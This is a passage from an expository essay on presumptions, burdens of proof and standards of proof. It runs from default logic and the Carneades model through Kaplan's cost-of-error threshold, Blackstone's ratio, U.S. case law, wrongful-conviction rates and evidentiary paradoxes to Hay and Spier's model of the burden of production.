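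Both strategies stop the presumption from operating, but they leave the case in different positions. If the tenant blocks the presumption, nobody has shown that the tenant did not get the notice, and the landlord may still prove that he delivered it by hand. Proof of the fire, by contrast, shows that the notice never came.

Some presumptions can be challenged in only one way. A conclusive presumption can be blocked but not destroyed. For example, a prosecutor may not argue that a nine-year-old was capable of theft, but may produce a birth certificate showing that the child was actually eleven. A standing presumption, such as the presumption of innocence, has no triggering fact to attack, so the prosecutor can overcome it only by proving guilt.

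French jurists at first treated the Napoleonic Code's presumption about births within 300 days of a husband's death as conclusive, so no evidence could rebut it. But a widow might have two successive births within those 300 days. The second child could not have been conceived while her husband was alive, so the presumption was clearly false in that case. Mendonca reports that jurists responded by reclassifying the presumption as rebuttable.

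A third strategy, which he leaves out, is to argue that the rule behind the presumption does not apply to the case at hand. *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*, by Prakken and Sartor, allows for such arguments, which philosophers call undercutting. Suppose the tenant shows that the post office lost half of that week's mail. The landlord did post the notice, and it may well have arrived, but the mailing is no longer much of a reason to presume so. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) takes a standard example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object's looking red is a reason to think it is red, unless a red light is shining on it, in which case the object may still be red but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

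### Two presumptions about the same tools

Suppose the borrower's street has two customs. People presume that somebody else's tools are not on offer, and they presume that an owner who says "help yourself" beside a shed is offering what is in it. As defaults, these are

D1: Owned : ¬C / ¬C  
D2: Offer : C / C

The tools belong to the neighbour and the neighbour did say the words, so both prerequisites hold. If the borrower applies D1 first, he concludes ¬C, and D2 then has no effect because it would contradict that conclusion. If he applies D2 first, he concludes C, and D1 has no effect. Both sets of conclusions pass Reiter's check. A cautious borrower could accept only what the two extensions share, but that would leave him with no conclusion about consent.

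The philosopher John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) deals with such conflicts by ranking the defaults. A higher-ranked default defeats a lower-ranked one if both apply and they support opposite conclusions. If D2 ranks higher, only the extension with C remains, so the borrower may take the tools. If D1 ranks higher, only the extension with ¬C remains, so he must leave them.

The ranking needs a justification too, and Horty lets further defaults supply it. The borrower might use these:

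Under D3, D2 ranks above D1 because a rule about a particular remark ranks above a rule about property in general. D4 gives the opposite ranking if the remark is ambiguous and its speaker can't be reached. In that case D1, which protects the speaker's property, ranks above D2.

D3 and D4 conflict in turn. D4 should win, because a specific remark deserves priority only if it is about the tools, and that is the very thing in doubt. So D1 ranks above D2, the borrower concludes ¬C, and the tools stay in the shed. If the neighbour had been holding the saw when he spoke, the remark would not have been ambiguous. D4 would not apply, D3 would put D2 on top, and the conclusion would be C. (A clear offer also changes the borrower's rights, besides being evidence about them.)

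Someone could still dispute the ranking of D4 over D3. The logic requires the borrower to state his priorities and shows what follows from them, but it doesn't determine which priorities he should have. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes software that lists pairs of rules with contradictory conclusions and leaves the user to prefer one side or restore equal priority.

### Putting burdens and standards into the logic

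Prakken and Sartor would question whether D1 and D2 belong on the same scale. They distinguish empirical presumptions, which rest on what usually happens, from legal ones, which rest on authority. Two empirical presumptions can be weighed against each other, but it makes no sense to weigh a legal presumption against evidence, because it is not evidence of anything. A legal presumption lapses once there is contrary evidence that would be good enough on its own.

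Their example is an Italian tax rule. When one spouse sells real estate to the other, the law presumes that the sale was a gift, which is taxed more heavily. John signs a contract to sell a house to his wife Mary, so the tax office may presume a gift. John then proves that Mary gave him a cheque for the full price. The presumption lapses, and the court should conclude that he sold the house. If the office then shows that John handed the money back, the court weighs the cheque against the repayment without using the presumption.

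They write such a presumption as

p ∧ ∼¬q ⇒ q

or "if p, and nobody has established that q is false, then presumably q". The formula needs both kinds of negation. There is a complication, because the marriage is also ordinary evidence of a gift, since couples more often give each other things than sell them. That evidence survives when the legal presumption lapses. The presumption of innocence leaves no such residue, because Prakken and Sartor think that most accused people are in fact guilty.

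If D1 is a legal presumption, the borrower should ask whether the half-remembered "help yourself" would be good enough evidence of consent on its own. It would not, so he gets the same answer as before. The two methods can give different answers when the evidence is good but not overwhelming, because a high-priority presumption can still defeat such evidence under Horty's ranking but not under Prakken and Sartor's account. Prakken and Sartor do accept that a legal system may require unusually strong evidence before a particular presumption gives way.

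If the cheque and the repayment are equally convincing, the court needs the burden of persuasion to decide the case. The side that bears the burden loses, whether that is the tax office having to prove a gift or John having to prove a sale. Prakken and Sartor regard the choice of who bears it as a matter of legal policy. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) shows formally how assigning the burden can settle a case that conflicting arguments would otherwise leave undecided.

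Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* models a trial as a game in which the sides take turns attacking each other's arguments. The side with the burden of persuasion must defeat every objection outright, while its opponent needs only a draw. The standard of proof determines how much stronger an argument must be to defeat an objection outright. Slightly stronger is enough on the balance of probabilities, but proof beyond reasonable doubt requires an argument so much stronger that the court would certainly accept its conclusion.

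They also use the game to separate the burdens of production and persuasion from a "tactical burden", which falls on whoever would probably lose if the evidence stopped there. Suppose the prosecution in a murder trial has proved an intentional killing. The defence now has the tactical burden, so it calls a witness who says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife. This shifts the tactical burden to the prosecution, which calls a witness who says that the accused had time to run away. The tactical burden then shifts back to the defence, which replies that this witness was a friend of the victim. If that discredits the testimony, the argument based on the knife threat holds again and the prosecution loses. The burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution throughout.

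The Carneades model, named after an ancient Greek sceptic, builds burdens into the premises of an argument. Gordon and colleagues distinguish three types:

| Type of premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary premise** | Needs support | Needs support |
| **Assumption** | Holds without support | Needs support |
| **Exception** | Defeats the argument only if supported | Defeats the argument only if supported |

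An earlier version of the model called assumptions "presumptions". Gordon and colleagues dropped the name because merely questioning a legal presumption does not oblige the other side to defend it. Godden distinguishes assumptions from presumptions in the same way.

Each statement in Carneades also has its own standard of proof. Suppose there is one usable argument for "the neighbour consented", the remark by the shed, and one against it, his complaint last year about a borrowed ladder. Under the weakest standard, "scintilla of evidence", the statement is acceptable because it needs only one usable argument in its favour. Under "best argument", it is acceptable only if the remark outranks the complaint. Under "dialectical validity", it is not acceptable, because that standard allows no usable argument against the statement.

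The choice of standard of proof can reverse a verdict even when the evidence stays the same. Gordon and colleagues reuse Prakken and Sartor's murder trial, stop it after the second witness, and suppose that the two witnesses are equally convincing. A criminal court must then accept the defendant's plea, because the prosecution's evidence does not outweigh the defendant's, but a civil court hearing a claim about the same killing must reject it, because the defendant's evidence has to outweigh the evidence against the plea. Gordon and colleagues do not claim that their standards capture the legal ones, and they leave "beyond a reasonable doubt" for later research.

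### Barred by the presumption, permitted in fact

Under the scintilla standard, "the neighbour consented" and "the neighbour did not consent" can both be acceptable at once, although they cannot both be true. Gordon and colleagues use this to show that acceptability differs from truth. A statement is acceptable if the arguments so far are enough to justify accepting it.

The same caution applies to the conclusions of default rules. Reiter thought of them as beliefs that later observations might overturn. If ¬C is a belief, the borrower can combine it with the rule about other people's tools and infer that taking the saw would violate the neighbour's rights. But D1 does not justify that inference. On Ullmann-Margalit's view it only tells him how to proceed, so its consequent would be better written as

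Treat(¬C)

The borrower can conclude from this that he should leave the tools alone, but not that the neighbour did not consent or that taking the tools would wrong the neighbour.

Suppose the neighbour did mean the tools. The borrower has had objective permission since the day of the wave, but the presumption still requires him to leave them in the shed. If he ignores it and takes the saw, he does only what the neighbour allowed, though he can be criticised for taking the risk on such poor evidence. If he follows it and the fence comes down, his restraint was reasonable but mistaken. When the neighbour lands and explains by phone what he meant, the borrower learns that he already had permission and can drop Treat(¬C).

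## Setting the standard of proof from the costs of error

Reiter's logic and the Carneades model show how a standard of proof can change a verdict, but not how high the standard should be. To set it, the American law professor John Kaplan proposed in "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process" (1968) that a jury consider how bad and how likely each of its two possible mistakes would be before choosing which to risk.

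### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that the defendant is guilty, or that the neighbour consented to lend his tools. Let W be the cost of mistaken action and M the cost of mistaken restraint. Someone who acts is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is

(1 − p)W

Someone who holds back is mistaken with probability p, so the expected cost of holding back is

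pM

Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)W < pM. Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), so one should act only when

p > W / (W + M)

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* give Kaplan's version as p > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the "disutility" of acquitting a guilty person and Di is that of convicting an innocent one. Multiplying the top and bottom by Di gives the formula above.

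Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Suppose the borrower thinks that using the saw without permission would be three times as bad as losing the fence. The threshold is then 3/4, and a half-remembered remark that makes permission 60% likely is not enough. If the fence is all that keeps a bull off a busy road, losing it might be three times as bad as using the saw without permission. The threshold falls to 1/4, and the same remark is plenty. (This assumes that the borrower must either take the tools or leave them. If the neighbour could answer the phone, asking would be a third option.)

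The best-known ratio for weighing wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals in criminal law comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the threshold for conviction is a probability of guilt of 10/11, or about 0.91. The fifteenth-century judge John Fortescue put the number of guilty people at twenty, the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale at five, and Benjamin Franklin at a hundred.

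| How many mistaken restraints are as bad as one mistaken action | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One third (the fence that holds back the bull) | 0.25 |
| One | 0.50 |
| Five (Hale) | 0.83 |
| Ten (Blackstone) | 0.91 |
| Twenty (Fortescue) | 0.95 |
| A hundred (Franklin) | 0.99 |

Fortescue treats a wrongful conviction as 20 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and Blackstone treats it as 10 times as bad. Doubling the ratio raises the probability of guilt required for conviction only from about 0.91 to 0.95, but a prosecutor needs evidence about twice as strong to reach the higher threshold.

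W is best read as how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit one, and M as how much worse it is to acquit a guilty person than to convict one. Several critics complained that Kaplan counted the harm of wrong verdicts but ignored the value of correct ones, which can change the threshold a great deal. Suppose someone scores a wrongful conviction at −10, a wrongful acquittal at −1 and each correct verdict at 0. The threshold is then 10/11, or about 0.91. If a correct conviction scores +4 instead, because it keeps a dangerous person off the streets, M rises from 1 to 5 and the threshold drops to 10/15, or about 0.67.

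Günther (2026) defends Kaplan's shortcut in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. He argues that a judge should aim only to give people what they deserve and spare them what they do not, and that correct convictions and correct acquittals do this equally well. His argument gives no weight to protecting future victims, so it leaves out much of what most people expect from criminal courts.

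Justice Harlan cited Kaplan's article in his *Winship* opinion and argued that the choice of a standard should reflect "the comparative social disutility" of the two errors. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion explains why W is so large in a criminal case. A convicted defendant may lose his liberty and will certainly be stigmatized. Everybody else also needs to be confident that the government cannot condemn them on doubtful proof, so a wrongful conviction also harms people who were never on trial.

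Neither opinion gave a number. Courts generally discourage attempts to explain "reasonable doubt" at all (Pi, Parisi and Luppi 2020). Kaplan saw a practical difficulty with numbers, because telling jurors to convict above a probability of 0.995 sounds like telling them to accept one mistake in every 200 convictions. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody has yet found a way to measure how strongly a person believes something. So 0.91 is Blackstone's preference expressed as a probability, and there is little reason to think that juries apply it.

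### When the two errors cost different amounts

In an ordinary lawsuit over money, W equals M, so the threshold is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. But the economist Hazel, in *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* (2024), lists many civil cases in which courts have treated one error as worse than the other. They include cases about citizenship, parental rights, deportation, withdrawing life support, and committing someone to a mental hospital.

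In *Addington v. Texas*, Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous, and he argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court had held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both standards and required a standard between them.

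The cost formula accounts for much of the Court's reasoning. Wrongful confinement harms the patient far more than wrongful release harms the state, so W exceeds M and a preponderance standard is too low. But W is smaller than in a criminal trial, because doctors and relatives keep watching a patient and can correct a mistaken commitment more easily than a prisoner can overturn a conviction. Wrongful release also harms a severely ill person who then goes without treatment, which makes M larger.

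The Court's other reason fits the formula less well. It doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, and worried that the criminal standard would keep desperately ill people out of hospital. But the difficulty of proving a fact affects p, not the threshold. If the costs justified a threshold of 0.91 and psychiatric evidence never raised p above 0.8, the right policy would be to commit nobody. The Court's unwillingness to accept that result suggests that it thought M was quite high.

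Courts can protect defendants in other ways too, as they do in defamation law. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Alabama had won $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained some false statements. The U.S. Supreme Court feared that such verdicts would silence true speech as well. Besides raising the standard of proof, it required officials who sue to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher knew this or was reckless about it, and it reviewed the facts itself. Hazel considers a higher standard of proof the most popular of these tools but the least reliable, because jurors have trouble telling the standards apart. The Court conceded in *Addington* that it knew of no studies directly on this point. If Hazel is right, working out whether a threshold should be 0.75 or 0.8 is of little use when a jury will hear only the words "clear and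 convincing".

The threshold can also fall below one half. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, imagines a woman who takes an anti-nausea drug while pregnant, has a child without arms, and sues the manufacturer for $1 million. A wrong verdict would cost either party the same $1 million, but the verdict also affects whether companies will sell similar drugs. Page supposes that if such a drug is harmful, it injures 1,000 children at a cost of $1 billion, and that harmful or not, it gives ten million women relief worth $30 each, or $300 million.

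Holding the company liable for a safe drug costs society the $300 million of relief. Letting it off for a harmful drug costs $1 billion minus that relief, or $700 million. The court should therefore find the company liable if the probability that the drug is harmful exceeds 300/(300 + 700), or 0.3, even if the drug is probably harmless. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, criticises conventional burdens of proof for ignoring such consequences, including effects on what people do before any trial.

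If costs set the standard of proof, it seems odd that American courts use the same standard for shoplifting and murder. Günther would let the standard vary with the punishment. For illustration, he counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity and sets the ratio of W to M equal to the number of units. Thirty years for murder gives a ratio of 10 and a threshold of 0.91. The Dutch maximum for shoplifting, four years and a fine of €27,500, gives a ratio of about 1.35 and a threshold of 0.57. On the same scale, the boy in *Winship*, who faced up to six years, would get a threshold of 0.67.

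These figures depend on Günther's assumption that a wrongful acquittal is equally bad whatever the crime. Most people think it worse to free a murderer than a shoplifter. If M rises in proportion to W, the ratio and the standard stay the same. Even if some errors are worse than others, there is a case for fixing the standard in advance. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to set standards case by case because the parties need to know from the outset who bears the risk of error. Kaplan thought that the right threshold varied with the crime and even with the defendant, which is hard to reconcile with treating defendants alike.

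### Why ten to one is not a count of errors

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that the same threshold of proof can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent ones. If Blackstone's remark is read as a target of ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction, a threshold of 0.91 will therefore not necessarily achieve it.

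Suppose that 1,000 people stand trial, 500 with a 0.95 probability of guilt and 500 with a 0.6 probability, and that juries judge these probabilities accurately. With a threshold of 0.91, juries convict everyone in the first group, including 25 innocent people (5%), and acquit everyone in the second, including 300 guilty people (60%). That makes 12 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

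Now suppose the evidence against the weaker group is much thinner, so their probability of guilt is 0.2. Juries still convict 25 innocent people but acquit only 100 guilty ones, or four wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If the probability is 0.02, juries acquit just 10 guilty people, and wrongful convictions outnumber wrongful acquittals. The ratio changes even though the threshold and the values behind it stay the same.

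A court could move the ratio back towards ten to one only by making worse decisions. If the court in the 4 to 1 version acquits 100 of the people whose probability of guilt is 0.95, wrongful convictions fall from 25 to 20 and wrongful acquittals rise from 100 to 195, which is close to Blackstone's ratio. But if each wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 350 wrongful acquittals to 395. DeKay therefore objects to aiming for a particular ratio of errors, but not to probability thresholds as such.

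Aiming for the fewest errors overall is no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that a threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected number of wrong verdicts, whatever the mix of cases. In the first version of the example, that threshold would lead juries to convict all 1,000 defendants. Errors would fall from 325 to 225, but all 225 would be convictions of innocent people, nine times as many as before. Harlan described this trade-off in *Winship*, and DeKay defends him against commentators who thought he was also promising a particular ratio of errors.

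### What the presumption of innocence adds

The presumption of innocence sets a starting point, so a defendant goes free if nobody proves anything against them. People also use the phrase for the high standard of proof that the prosecution must meet, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. The *Winship* majority connected them when it wrote that the reasonable-doubt standard "provides concrete substance for the presumption of innocence".

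A legal system could have either the starting point or the high threshold without the other. Defendants in civil cases have the starting point, because a plaintiff who offers no evidence loses, but the threshold is only 0.5. A court that required a probability of 0.91 but told jurors that the police rarely charge innocent people would give defendants the high threshold without the starting point. Some defendants would then be close to conviction before any witness testified.

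The cost formula shows how much worse a wrongful conviction must be than a wrongful acquittal to justify Ullmann-Margalit's presumption of innocence where nine out of ten defendants are guilty. If that rate is the only information about a defendant, the probability of guilt, p, is 0.9, and acquittal has the lower expected cost only if the cost of a wrongful conviction, W, is more than nine times the cost of a wrongful acquittal, M. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one only just meets this condition. If nineteen in twenty defendants were guilty, p would be 0.95, and with the same ratio the formula would favour convicting every defendant without a trial.

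To avoid this, some theorists interpret the presumption as a rule about the prior probability, which is the probability of guilt that a juror should start from before hearing evidence. It matters because of Bayes' theorem, which in its simplest form is

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. Blackstone's threshold of 10/11 corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. A juror who starts from even odds, as the American judge Richard Posner proposed, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 10 to exceed that threshold.

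Günther thinks that even odds are too generous to the prosecution. He sets the prior at one minus the threshold, so a more serious charge carries a stronger presumption of innocence. With Blackstone's threshold the prior is 1/11, or odds of 1 to 10, and the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 100 to convict. One merit of this rule is that it gives every judge the same starting point. In one of his examples, changing the prior from 0.12 to 0.13 turns an acquittal into a conviction, and he reasonably objects to letting the verdict depend so heavily on a judge's hunch.

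However, Günther's proposal counts the cost of wrongful convictions twice, once in the threshold and again in the prior. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and the evidence against one of them has a likelihood ratio of 50. The probability of guilt is then 50/51, or 0.98, well above Blackstone's threshold. Günther's judge starts from odds of 1 to 10, reaches only 5 to 1, or 0.83, and acquits. One can favour acquittal here, but it doesn't minimise expected costs on the best available estimate of the probability of guilt. If wrongful convictions are bad enough to justify acquitting, it would be clearer to raise W and leave the prior alone.

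Others would base the prior on facts, such as how many people had the opportunity to commit the crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Norman Fenton and Martin Neil applied a Bayesian model to the case of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. They started from a probability of guilt of about 0.08. The evidence at trial, including bruising and the absence of any sign of disease, raised it to 0.70, well short of 0.91. Later evidence that one of the boys had been ill cut it to less than 0.005. Such facts constrain a juror's prior but don't determine it, because a defendant belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of guilt. Some of those rates might exceed the threshold, in which case the prosecution would need no evidence.

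The presumption of innocence probably doesn't require any particular prior. It is better understood as a limit on which reasons may count. Jurors may not treat an arrest, a charge or the guilt of other defendants as evidence against this one, even if these facts are informative, and they must acquit if the evidence at trial does not persuade them. In *Davis v. United States* (1895), a trial judge told jurors to convict a man of murder if the evidence about his sanity was evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction without needing to say how likely defendants are to be sane. This fits Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between proceeding as if something were true and believing it. The cost formula cannot produce this limit on reasons, because it uses any information that changes p.

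### How often courts convict the wrong person

Whether the present standard of proof is high enough depends partly on how many innocent people courts convict under it, and nobody can simply count them. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains that American appeals mostly concern procedural errors and rarely clear anyone. Exonerations usually come later, when compelling new evidence happens to turn up.

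The best-known estimate is in "Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death" (2014), by the law professor Samuel Gross and colleagues. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, had been exonerated by the end of that period. This figure understates the problem because lawyers and judges look hardest for mistakes when somebody faces execution, and many prisoners leave death row for a life sentence before anyone has finished looking. Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study early. They estimated that at least 4.1% would eventually have been exonerated if everyone sentenced to death had stayed under threat of execution.

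Gross and colleagues considered 4.1% a conservative estimate of the share of people sentenced to death who are innocent, because some innocent prisoners never find the evidence that would clear them. But exoneration is a legal decision, and a few of the people exonerated may be guilty. More importantly, the estimate does not apply to crimes such as burglary or drug possession, because death sentences are a tiny and unusual fraction of all convictions. The police are under great pressure to solve murders, which may lead to more mistakes, but the courts also examine capital cases unusually closely.

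A very different figure, 0.027%, appears in Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006). Scalia quoted a prosecutor, Joshua Marquis, who had taken the known exonerations over fifteen years, multiplied them by about ten to be generous, and divided by 15 million felony convictions. This method is poor because it treats the lack of an investigation as evidence of accuracy, and nobody re-examined the great majority of those convictions. The difference matters to public opinion. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, a study of Japanese attitudes, cites a finding by Wu that news of wrongful convictions affects people's views of the death penalty more as the rate rises, with a tipping point between 1% and 4.1%.

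Charles Loeffler, Jordan Hyatt and Greg Ridgeway (2019) later surveyed people entering Pennsylvania's prisons and estimated from their answers that about 6% were innocent of the crime they were imprisoned for. Prisoners have reasons to deny guilt, but they have less to gain by doing so in an anonymous survey. Two 2026 compilations of European cases identify causes of wrongful conviction but not rates. *European exonerations* found a false confession in 51 of 144 cases, and an official review body had taken part in only 12. The number of known cases may therefore be small because few places have anyone whose job is to look for them.

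If juries perfectly applied the threshold of 0.91 implied by Blackstone's ratio, up to 9% of the people they convicted could still be innocent. A false-conviction rate of 4% therefore would not prove that juries ignore the reasonable-doubt standard. Anyone who finds that rate intolerable for executions should conclude that Blackstone's ratio is too low for death-penalty cases.

Wrongful acquittals are even harder to count. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *The Law's Flaws* (2016) that people badly underestimate them. A guilty person who goes free has no reason to reopen the case, and the rule against trying anyone twice for the same crime usually prevents the prosecution from doing so. Prosecutors also drop many cases against guilty people because they do not expect to win, so acquittals at trial are only part of the total. Laudan wanted M to include the crimes guilty people commit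 after going free, which would lower the threshold.

He was right that M includes harm to real people who never appear in court. But a wrongful conviction often harms such people too, because it closes the case while the real offender is still free. In 12 of the 15 Dutch exonerations in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, somebody else had committed the crime. After an acquittal, the police can keep looking. Counting future victims therefore raises both W and M, and it is not obvious which way the threshold should move.

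### Gatecrashers and prisoners

The formula treats a probability the same way wherever it comes from, and many philosophers and lawyers think this is wrong. Their standard example, from L. Jonathan Cohen, is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that this spectator sneaked in is 0.501, which is above the civil threshold, but hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win. The same argument would let them win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

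The example is less damaging than it looks. Finding everyone liable would produce 499 errors, and finding no one liable would produce 501. The difference of two ticket prices would not cover the cost of even one of the thousand lawsuits, so a court that minimised all costs would dismiss the organisers' claims.

Charles Nesson's example of the prisoners is an objection to setting the standard of proof from the costs of error. A hundred prisoners are in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner's probability of guilt is 0.99. Blackstone's ratio treats a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so convicting all 100 has a cost of 10 and acquitting them all has a cost of 99. Most people still think the evidence is insufficient to convict, even though convicting has a much lower cost.

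The legal scholar David Kaye replies that when a party offers only a statistic, the court should wonder why and lower the probability it assigns to that party's claim accordingly. This works well when a plaintiff could have looked for witnesses and did not, but it helps less in the prisoners example, where by stipulation there is no other evidence to find.

Others accept the formula's verdict and think the intuition is mistaken. Eyewitnesses are often wrong, yet juries convict on their testimony without feeling that they have gambled. Courts also accept some evidence that is almost entirely statistical. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a Missouri judge who held that a DNA match could by itself support a guilty verdict if the chance that it came from someone else was one in a quintillion. But a DNA match seems importantly different from the headcount in the yard. The test would almost certainly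 have come out differently if the defendant had not left the blood, whereas the headcount would have been the same whether or not this prisoner joined the attack. Perhaps a court needs both a high probability of guilt and evidence that depends on what the defendant did. The cost formula doesn't include the second requirement, so anyone who accepts it has to add it separately.

### A right not to be punished while innocent

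Convicting all 100 prisoners means knowingly imprisoning one innocent person, though nobody knows which one. Many people object to this even if it does more good than harm overall. They think an innocent person has a right not to be punished, and that the benefits of punishing the other 99 cannot justify violating that right.

Kaplan's method faces a starker version of the objection. Suppose that a town is sure a defendant is guilty and will riot if he goes free, but the jury knows he is innocent. A juror who counts the riot against acquittal may prefer to convict him. W is then negative, and the formula favours conviction even when p is zero. DeKay notes that Kaplan had seen this possibility. Conversely, if the penalty is harsh enough, such as hanging for stealing a handkerchief, a juror may prefer to acquit even a thief who is certainly guilty.

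Günther avoids the problem by having judges consider only two consequences, undeserved punishment and the failure to punish those who deserve it, and ignore all others, including riots and deterrence. On his account, a wrongful conviction is then always worse than a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold is always above one half and nobody convicts a person they know to be innocent. This gives the right answer, but only because the restriction on consequences already assumes that an innocent person may not be punished to keep the peace.

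Another defence applies the calculation to the whole system instead of the single case. The philosopher John Rawls argued in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) that an institution with the power to punish innocent people whenever it seemed useful would be dangerous and frightening, so a sensible designer would never set one up. This argument is persuasive about the riot but less so about the prisoners, because a rule that allowed convictions at a 0.99 probability of guilt would frighten few people outside prison.

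A right that allowed no risk of punishing the innocent would rule out criminal courts, since all of them make mistakes. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Addington* that the state does not have to guarantee error-free convictions. A more workable right would limit the risk that courts may impose on each person and require courts to look seriously at that person's own conduct. The 100 prisoners could all complain that nobody had looked seriously at theirs. Under such a right, costs could still help set the standard of proof, but no saving, however large, could justify lowering it so far that the risk exceeded the limit.

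When a careful jury convicts an innocent person on strong evidence, that person has been wronged, even if no juror is to blame. The jury was permitted to convict only relative to the evidence it had, so the state owes the person release and compensation once their innocence is discovered.

### Comparing stories instead of probabilities

Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), reject the assumption that jurors should work with probabilities. Under their relative plausibility theory, jurors compare the two sides' stories and decide which makes more sense. A good story is coherent, fits the evidence, covers most of it, and explains how one event led to another. Allen and Stein believe that courts already work this way and that it suits how ordinary people reason.

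Their main argument against probabilities is the conjunction paradox. Suppose a buyer sues a seller and has to prove both that they made a contract and that the seller failed to deliver the goods. The two claims are independent, and each has a probability of 0.7. The buyer has proved each one by a preponderance, so the buyer should win under the conventional rules. But the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the seller wins on a simple probability test.

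The law professor Edward Cheng tries to defend a probabilistic standard of proof by having courts compare specific stories, as scientists compare hypotheses. The seller has to choose one story, and may not argue that either there was no contract or he delivered. The probability that there was no contract is 0.3, and the probability that there was a contract and he delivered is 0.21. The buyer's story, that there was a contract and the seller didn't deliver, is more probable than either, at 0.49.

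It is less clear that the buyer ought to win. If the evidence makes it 51% likely that the seller owes nothing, making him pay is more likely to be a mistake than not making him pay. A defender of the cost formula can say that the probability test is right and that the error is checking each claim separately. This matters more in criminal trials, where *Winship* requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up the crime. If a crime has three independent elements and the prosecution proves each to 0.91, the probability that the defendant committed it is only about 0.75. A court that followed Blackstone's ratio would have to apply the threshold to the whole charge.

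Relative plausibility handles the rodeo and prison yard cases better than the formula does. The rodeo organisers have a headcount but no account of how this spectator got in, so jurors have no story to find plausible. The theory also describes real trials better, since jurors hear stories from witnesses and aren't given a value for p.

Comparing the two sides' stories is not enough to decide a criminal case. The prosecution's story may be the better of two poor ones, and a jury that convicted on that basis would be applying something close to the civil standard. Jurors have to acquit if there is a reasonably plausible story in which the defendant is innocent, even when the story of guilt is more plausible. How plausible the innocent story has to be depends on how much worse it is to imprison an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

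## Who must bring the evidence, and how the rule changes conduct

A court can apply a standard of proof or compare two stories only after someone brings it evidence. Gathering evidence costs money, often far less for one side than for the other. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) treats the burden of production as a way to keep that cost down.

### Putting the burden where it costs least

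Suppose a driver leaves a car in a parking garage and comes back to find it dented. The driver blames careless staff, and the garage denies it. Hay and Spier assume that both sides know what the evidence shows, that the court will see either all of it or none of it, and that producing it costs less than the amount in dispute.

If the driver bears the burden, the driver will produce the evidence only if it shows that the garage's staff were careless, because producing it costs money and would not otherwise win the case. The garage will produce nothing, because the evidence would hurt it if its staff were careless, and it will win without the evidence if they were careful. If the garage bears the burden, it will produce the evidence only if its staff were careful, and the driver will produce nothing.

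The expected cost of giving someone the burden is therefore that person's cost of producing the evidence multiplied by the probability that the person is right. If p is the probability that the staff were careless, the driver should bear the burden when

p × driver's cost < (1 − p) × garage's cost

Suppose the driver would have to spend $1,000 to get the evidence, because it means demanding and searching weeks of security footage, but the garage could get it for only $100.

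| Probability that the staff were careless | Expected cost if the driver bears the burden | Expected cost if the garage bears it | Who should bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 | 0.6 × $100 = $60 | The garage |
| 5% | 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 | 0.95 × $100 = $95 | The driver |

When the probability that the garage was careless is 40%, the garage should bear the burden, even though it is probably in the right, because it can get the footage so easily. When the probability is 5%, the driver should bear it, despite paying ten times as much for the same evidence. If the garage had the burden, it would have to prove its care in nineteen cases out of twenty, whereas the driver would have to prove carelessness in only one. The garage should bear the burden when the probability is above one in eleven, or about 9%, and the driver should bear it when the probability is lower.

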